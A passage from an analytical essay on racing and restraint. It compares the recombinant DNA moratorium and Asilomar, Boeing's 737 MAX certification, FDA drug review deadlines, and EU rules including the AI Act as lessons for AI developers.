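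The physicists withheld publication to slow Germany down, but they continued their own research and eventually worked on the American bomb. In that sense, the censorship of 1940 was a way of winning a race. Only the restraint between American laboratories resembles what AI developers would need.

### The Berg letter

Biologists in 1974 wanted to stop the experiments themselves. They had recently learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA at chosen points and joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to take genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, join them to other DNA, and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague objected, and Berg put off that part of the work. By 1974, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, other scientists were asking for materials to do the same kind of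 experiment. "I was really shocked," Berg said. His restraint had not removed the danger, because others could still do the work he had put off.

In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as the small loops that bacteria carry. The letter urged care with some other experiments, but not a halt, and admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated". It also called for an international meeting early the next year, so scientists knew roughly when they could reconsider.

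Several of the signatories, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had done the work that prompted the concern. They were asking others to give up experiments that they themselves were among the best placed to do. This probably made their request more believable than Szilard's had been in Paris.

Some scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the halt as "universally observed". Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, for instance, pledged to stop experiments of the first type that he had already begun. Nobody inspected laboratories, so we know only that no breach came to light. But scientists earn credit by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach.

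### Asilomar and the power of the funder

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. They voted overwhelmingly that work should resume with safeguards (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Only four or five people opposed the final statement as a whole, including Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed Berg's letter. Watson had already called for the halt to end without strict new rules, and another biologist asked him what had changed in six months.

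Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out safeguards matched to the estimated risk, from laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the lowest level to air locks and showers at the highest. For riskier work, scientists would use weakened bacteria that could hardly multiply outside a laboratory. They would still put off some experiments, including those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous organisms.

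The threat of outside control may have helped the scientists agree. On the evening before the vote, lawyers told them that they could be liable for accidents and that the government would insist on a say. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves.

The day after the conference, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH by then, chose guidelines over regulations with legal penalties. Scientists followed them partly out of professional duty and partly for fear of losing their grants, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Between 1976 and 1979,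 members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, but none became law.

A funder can do part of an authority's job by withdrawing grants from laboratories that break the rules. Suppose, for illustration, that a forbidden experiment is worth 10 to a laboratory and its grants are worth 50. The laboratory will obey if it thinks the funder has more than a one-in-five chance of finding out. But the funder can't deter a company that has no grants, even if it is certain to find out.

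The NIH could therefore bind only those it funded. This left a small gap in the 1970s, because few private laboratories used the technique. According to the National Library of Medicine, the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their own legal powers to make those few comply, while Canada and several western European countries chose to follow the guidelines. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff complained that the NIH had a conflict of interest, because it both funded most of the research and policed it.

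### The two attempts compared

| | Fission, spring 1939 | Fission in the US, from 1940 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | Two doing the crucial experiment; several others asked to keep quiet | All American laboratories working on fission | Many laboratories in several countries |
| Value of being first | Scientific credit; money for nuclear power | Credit, which authors could claim later | Scientific credit; products still distant |
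| Visibility of a breach | Immediate, but too late to undo | Editors could stop a paper before printing | Probably visible once published |
| Agreement on the danger | Weak | Strong, once France was falling | Broad agreement on caution, not on the size of the risk |
| Length | A few weeks | Most of the war | About seven months, then rules |
| Who could punish | Nobody in practice | Journals, by refusing papers | Nobody during the halt; the NIH afterwards |

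In 1939 Columbia and Paris failed to cooperate, even though they were the only two groups doing the crucial experiment and small groups often find cooperation easier. A breach was impossible to hide, but detecting one didn't help because nobody could make a published fact secret again, and retaliation would only have spread more facts.

In the attempts that succeeded, the participants agreed more about the danger and had less to lose from waiting. We can't tell which difference mattered most, because there are only three episodes and they differ in many ways.

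### Whether Asilomar proves that voluntary restraint works

The Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder* notes that Asilomar has become a standard example of scientists reaching agreement on a difficult question. People usually take it to show that experts can restrain themselves without a law. The seven months before the conference are good evidence for this, because scientists in several countries held back even though no common authority, or even a funder, had ordered them to. This counts against the strong version of the claim that developers race because no authority governs them all.

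But the halt was short and covered only two types of experiment. A scientist who obeyed it could do other recombinant work in the meantime and expect a decision by early 1975. Watson's and Cohen's votes suggest that support might have weakened if the halt had gone on much longer. The restrictions after Asilomar lasted until the end of 1978 with little relaxation, but by then the NIH could withdraw grants, so this is better evidence of what a funder can do than of voluntary restraint.

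Commercial rewards were also distant. Scientists already hoped to make drugs such as insulin with modified bacteria, but Berg and colleagues wrote in 1975 that the technique still had "no practical application". Biologists competed hard for credit and could have lost a discovery to a rival by delaying, but no company would have lost most of its customers.

A third objection is that the hazards turned out to be smaller than scientists had feared. By 1977 experts had largely dismissed the idea that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become a dangerous germ, and the NIH eased its rules in 1979 after experiments with the bacterium had caused no harm. So Asilomar can't show that voluntary restraint prevents disasters, since there may have been none to prevent. But the restraint was still real, because many scientists in 1974 thought the danger might be serious. Fredrickson reasonably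 argues that we shouldn't judge their decision by what they learned later.

The low risk probably made the rules easier to keep, because each year brought reasons to relax them. Nobody found out whether biologists would have accepted a permanent ban on their most valuable experiments if the evidence had shown a high risk.

### What AI developers share with the scientists

Some of the conditions that helped in 1974 hold for AI developers. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and the leaders of several have publicly asked for restraint, as Berg's committee did. Many of the companies' employees did the same in the letter of July 2026. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced that year were also short and limited to certain kinds of work, and rivals seem able to manage this kind of restraint without an authority.

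But developers disagree about the danger much as the physicists of 1939 did, and a company that saw as little danger as Joliot did would probably carry on too.

AI developers also stand to gain much more, and sooner, than the scientists did in either case. Szilard and Breit could protect a physicist's claim to a discovery by recording the date of a paper, but no such record can protect a company's market position while it waits. And while a biologist had to publish a forbidden experiment to get much credit for it, an AI company can profit from a secret model by using it to write code or improve its next model.

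AI developers have no equivalent of the NIH either. Investors and suppliers of computing power could cut a company off for breaking an agreement, but they usually make more money when it grows quickly. A government could attach conditions to its own AI contracts without waiting for a new law, much as the NIH did with grants. This would work only on companies that valued those contracts more than what they could gain by going faster.

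## Racing under a regulator: aircraft, medicines and AI in Europe

Aircraft makers and drug companies already compete under the kind of authority that AI developers mostly lack. In the United States, federal agencies must approve new airliners before they carry passengers and new medicines before they go on sale. But such an authority is not enough to end racing. Boeing rushed the 737 MAX at the expense of safety, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within about two years, killing 346 people.

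### Boeing's answer to Airbus

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces the pressure on Boeing to December 2010. Airbus had just launched the A320neo, with new engines meant to cut fuel use by up to 15%. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. He thought the right answer was probably a completely new aircraft towards the end of the decade.

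That spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, reportedly told Boeing that he was about to order hundreds from Airbus. In July American ordered 260 Airbus aircraft, half of them A320neos. It also agreed to buy 100 737s of the existing model and 100 with new engines, a version Boeing had by then decided to offer. An industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost Boeing about $3 billion to develop, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

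This is good evidence of racing, because Albaugh had described Boeing's preferred schedule before the company learned that it might lose American Airlines. It is weaker evidence of carelessness, because an update to a proven aircraft can be safer than a new design. Regulators grounded Boeing's all-new 787 in 2013 after two battery incidents, and US accident investigators found weak FAA oversight and mistaken safety assumptions by Boeing there too. The hurry to match the A320neo therefore can't explain all of Boeing's failures.

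### The price of a simulator session

The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wings, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to switch to the MAX without training in a simulator. In December 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing $391 million with this customer alone.

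The target affected what Boeing told the FAA. At a meeting in June 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing shared the test result with the FAA, though no rule required it to.

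In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Within hours, FAA officials who didn't know about the change agreed that Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA later accepted computer lessons for pilots that it expected to take about two hours.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. Indonesian investigators found that the sensor was wrong by 21 degrees and that a warning meant to show when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on that aircraft. Boeing had known of this defect for more than a year without telling airlines. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157.

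### Inspectors on Boeing's payroll

The FAA delegates part of its certification work to selected Boeing employees, who check their own company's designs. They know the aircraft well, but Boeing pays them and controls their careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived "undue pressure". At least four of the employees doing this work knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. Another had agreed to the plan to play down MCAS.

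The committee's staff blamed "regulatory capture" for the FAA's weak oversight. But a special committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation was a useful part of it. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification followed the rules. If so, the rules were inadequate, because an aircraft with such a dangerous fault could satisfy them.

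The case seriously weakens the view that creating an authority is enough. It weakens the modest reading of the missing-authority explanation less, because Boeing didn't openly defy a limit that the FAA was enforcing. The FAA set safety standards but not a pace of development, and it relied on Boeing to learn whether the MAX met those standards. After two similar crashes, regulators did use their power. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft, and the FAA followed on 13 March 2019.

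### Boeing's own losses

Boeing's mistake also hurt the company, which by January 2020 put the cost of the crisis at almost $19 billion. Avoiding simulator training was worth up to $391 million in its contract with Southwest. On those figures alone, avoiding the training wasn't worth it if doing so raised the chance of such a loss by more than about 2 percentage points. The true break-even point was higher because other airlines also wanted to avoid the training.

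Shared risk therefore can't be the whole explanation, because Boeing bore a large part of the loss. Its managers seem to have misjudged the danger, assuming that pilots who had never heard of MCAS would handle a failure. Their personal incentives also differed from the company's. Boeing gave the MAX's chief engineer restricted stock options after the first flight, partly to thank him for keeping to the schedule. An engineer who finds a problem before that flight may delay the schedule, while the crash this might prevent is years away and may never happen.

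*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists corporate indifference separately from race dynamics as something that makes AI accidents more likely, and Boeing's conduct could be an example of either. Critics blame the company's growing attention to shareholders after it merged with a rival, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997. Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back shares between 2013 and 2019, more than four times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft. Competition from Airbus may have forced Boeing to respond quickly, but Boeing could have afforded more testing.

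### Medicines and the race to file

American drug law shows how a regulator can resist a company that wants a quick decision. In September 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already in use in Europe. Approval was then automatic unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor reviewing the drug, kept asking for more evidence, and each request restarted the 60 days, while the company pressed her to decide. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval and required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

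Drug companies still race under these rules. In 2014 Amgen and a partnership of Sanofi and Regeneron were developing similar cholesterol-lowering drugs, and Amgen applied for approval first. Sanofi and Regeneron paid another company $67.5 million for a voucher for a faster review. The FDA approved their drug on 24 July 2015, about five weeks before Amgen's.

Both sides had already tested their drugs on thousands of patients, and no voucher could excuse them from that. The companies competed by planning trials well, recruiting patients quickly and buying an earlier place in the queue. They were still rewarded for being first, so they still hurried, but the rule stopped them from saving time in the most dangerous way, by skipping trials. This differs from Gan's model, where audits make development safer but the labs respond by going faster, because a drug company can't make up for a slow trial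 by selling an unapproved drug.

Companies run most of these trials themselves, so the protection comes from having FDA staff, who don't work for the companies, examine the data and decide whether it is good enough.

### Reviewers with a deadline

The FDA's staff can also come under time pressure. Since 1992 drug companies have helped pay for reviews through fees, and the FDA has agreed to targets for finishing them. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Average review times had fallen from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. This helped patients, since slow reviews also delay drugs that work.

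*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that FDA approvals bunched in the weeks before review deadlines, and compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that the drugs approved close to a deadline were two to three times as likely to leave the market over safety concerns. They were also two to seven times as likely to receive a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

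These were the figures at publication, before the team corrected some of its data. The FDA said it could not reproduce the results. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. It approved each of the two cholesterol drugs on its deadline day, for example. The comparison group of drugs approved early was therefore small and possibly unusual, since those drugs may have been the easy cases.

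Safety withdrawals are also rare, so reclassifying a single drug can change the ratios substantially. Suppose 4 out of 100 drugs approved near the deadline are later withdrawn, compared with 2 out of 100 others, making the first group's rate twice as high. If researchers then find that one of those 4 drugs belongs in the second group, each group has 3 withdrawals and the rates are almost equal.

Carpenter and other colleagues published a follow-up in 2012, and FDA researchers Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli challenged its analysis in a comment, *Time Enough for Safety*. The FDA had an interest in defending its reviews, but it also had the most detailed records of them. The bunching is good evidence that deadlines change when reviewers decide, but the evidence that deadlines make approved drugs more dangerous is much weaker.

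Politicians can add to this pressure. In October 2025 the FDA chose the first nine recipients of a new "national priority" voucher, promising them a review in one to two months. Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman, complained in a letter to the agency's head that outsiders could not see how it had picked them. A voucher gives a company a large advantage over its rivals, and the FDA's reviewers have to work at the promised speed.

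### Late launches in Europe

European law has delayed some AI products. When Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, it left out the European Union. It planned to launch there in June but postponed after Ireland's data protection regulator objected that Google hadn't given it enough information about privacy. Google launched Bard there in July, after giving users clearer explanations and more control over their data.

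| Product | First launch | Launch in the EU | Delay | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Data protection |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Data protection |
| Apple's AI features for iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Competition |

None of these laws was written to slow AI development. The companies' explanations also deserve some scepticism. Apple, for example, was fighting the EU's competition rules and had an interest in making them look bad for consumers.

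The delays also did little to slow the underlying technology. In May 2023, while Europeans were still waiting for Bard, Google gave the chatbot a better language model, PaLM 2, and opened it to about 180 countries and territories.

An example with invented numbers shows why a company would delay its launch only in Europe. Suppose a chatbot would earn 100 a month worldwide, including 20 in the EU, and European rules require three months of extra work before launch. Waiting everywhere would cost the company 300 in income and put it behind its competitors, while waiting only in Europe would cost 60. The sensible choice is to launch elsewhere and keep developing.

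After the United States tightened its drug rules in 1962, many drugs reached British patients years before American ones, a gap critics called the "drug lag". Companies could sell in Britain while they waited for the FDA. But today all the rich markets require large trials, so a drug company can't escape them by avoiding one country. An AI developer that avoids Europe can still sell in the United States, where no federal agency has to approve its model.

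### What the AI Act can reach

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further than the laws that delayed Bard, because it regulates AI models themselves. Since August 2025 developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them. Developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model is presumed to belong in this group if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

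In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Developers must tell the Commission that a model meets the threshold, but they can then release it without approval unless the Commission intervenes.

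The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. This is a weak deterrent for a company growing very fast. For Anthropic, a fine in 2026 could reach about $138 million, or roughly a day and a half of revenue at its rate in the first half of that year. The Commission's power to withdraw a model matters more, because a company could lose its European customers to a rival.

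The Act could still affect development outside Europe. Companies sometimes apply European rules worldwide because separate versions cost more, a pattern that the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". Safety testing could plausibly work in a similar way, because a developer that found faults while testing a model for the Commission would struggle to justify fixing them only for Europeans. That could make models safer without slowing their development.

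Too few months have passed since August 2026 to tell whether this is happening. OpenAI and Anthropic did not attribute their pauses that year to European law. The earlier delays are evidence that regulation changed where and when companies released products, but not that it changed the pace of development.

### Which features of an authority matter

The three regimes differ in who must prove what, and when.

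| | Airliners in the US | Medicines in the US | General-purpose AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Required | Required | Not required |
| Who judges the tests | The FAA, partly through the maker's own staff | FDA staff | The developer first; the Commission may check |
| Rivals covered | All who sell there | All who sell there | All who sell there |
| Similar rules in other large markets | Yes | Yes | Few |

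When a product needs approval before release, the company bears the consequences of missing evidence. A drug company that sends the FDA poor data can't sell the drug, whereas an AI developer that sends the Commission poor data can keep its model on sale while officials ask for more. But Boeing also needed approval, and got it by keeping important facts from the FAA officials who granted it. The FAA had more formal power than the Commission, but this helped little while Boeing's own employees decided what the agency was told.

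Liability can help where regulators miss something, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for faults itself. But the prospect of enormous losses didn't make Boeing careful enough with the MAX. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so a developer worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it. A revised EU law makes companies liable for injuries from defective software, including AI, in products sold from 9 December 2026, but it will be more useful against ordinary harms than against a catastrophe.

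Coverage may be the hardest feature to copy. A rule on sales can control the pace of an industry if companies have no other large market, as with medicines. AI developers have other markets, and they can also profit from a model they never sell. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, while the waiting period in Amodei's proposed American law would cover this stage.

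A stricter authority could also do harm. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, the victims and their families will know whom to blame, but patients who die waiting for a good drug may never learn that it existed. Regulators therefore have an incentive to be too slow, the opposite of the incentive competing companies face. An AI regulator with the power to refuse approval would have the same incentive as the FDA but less evidence to go on, because there is not yet an agreed test for AI as informative as a large clinical trial.
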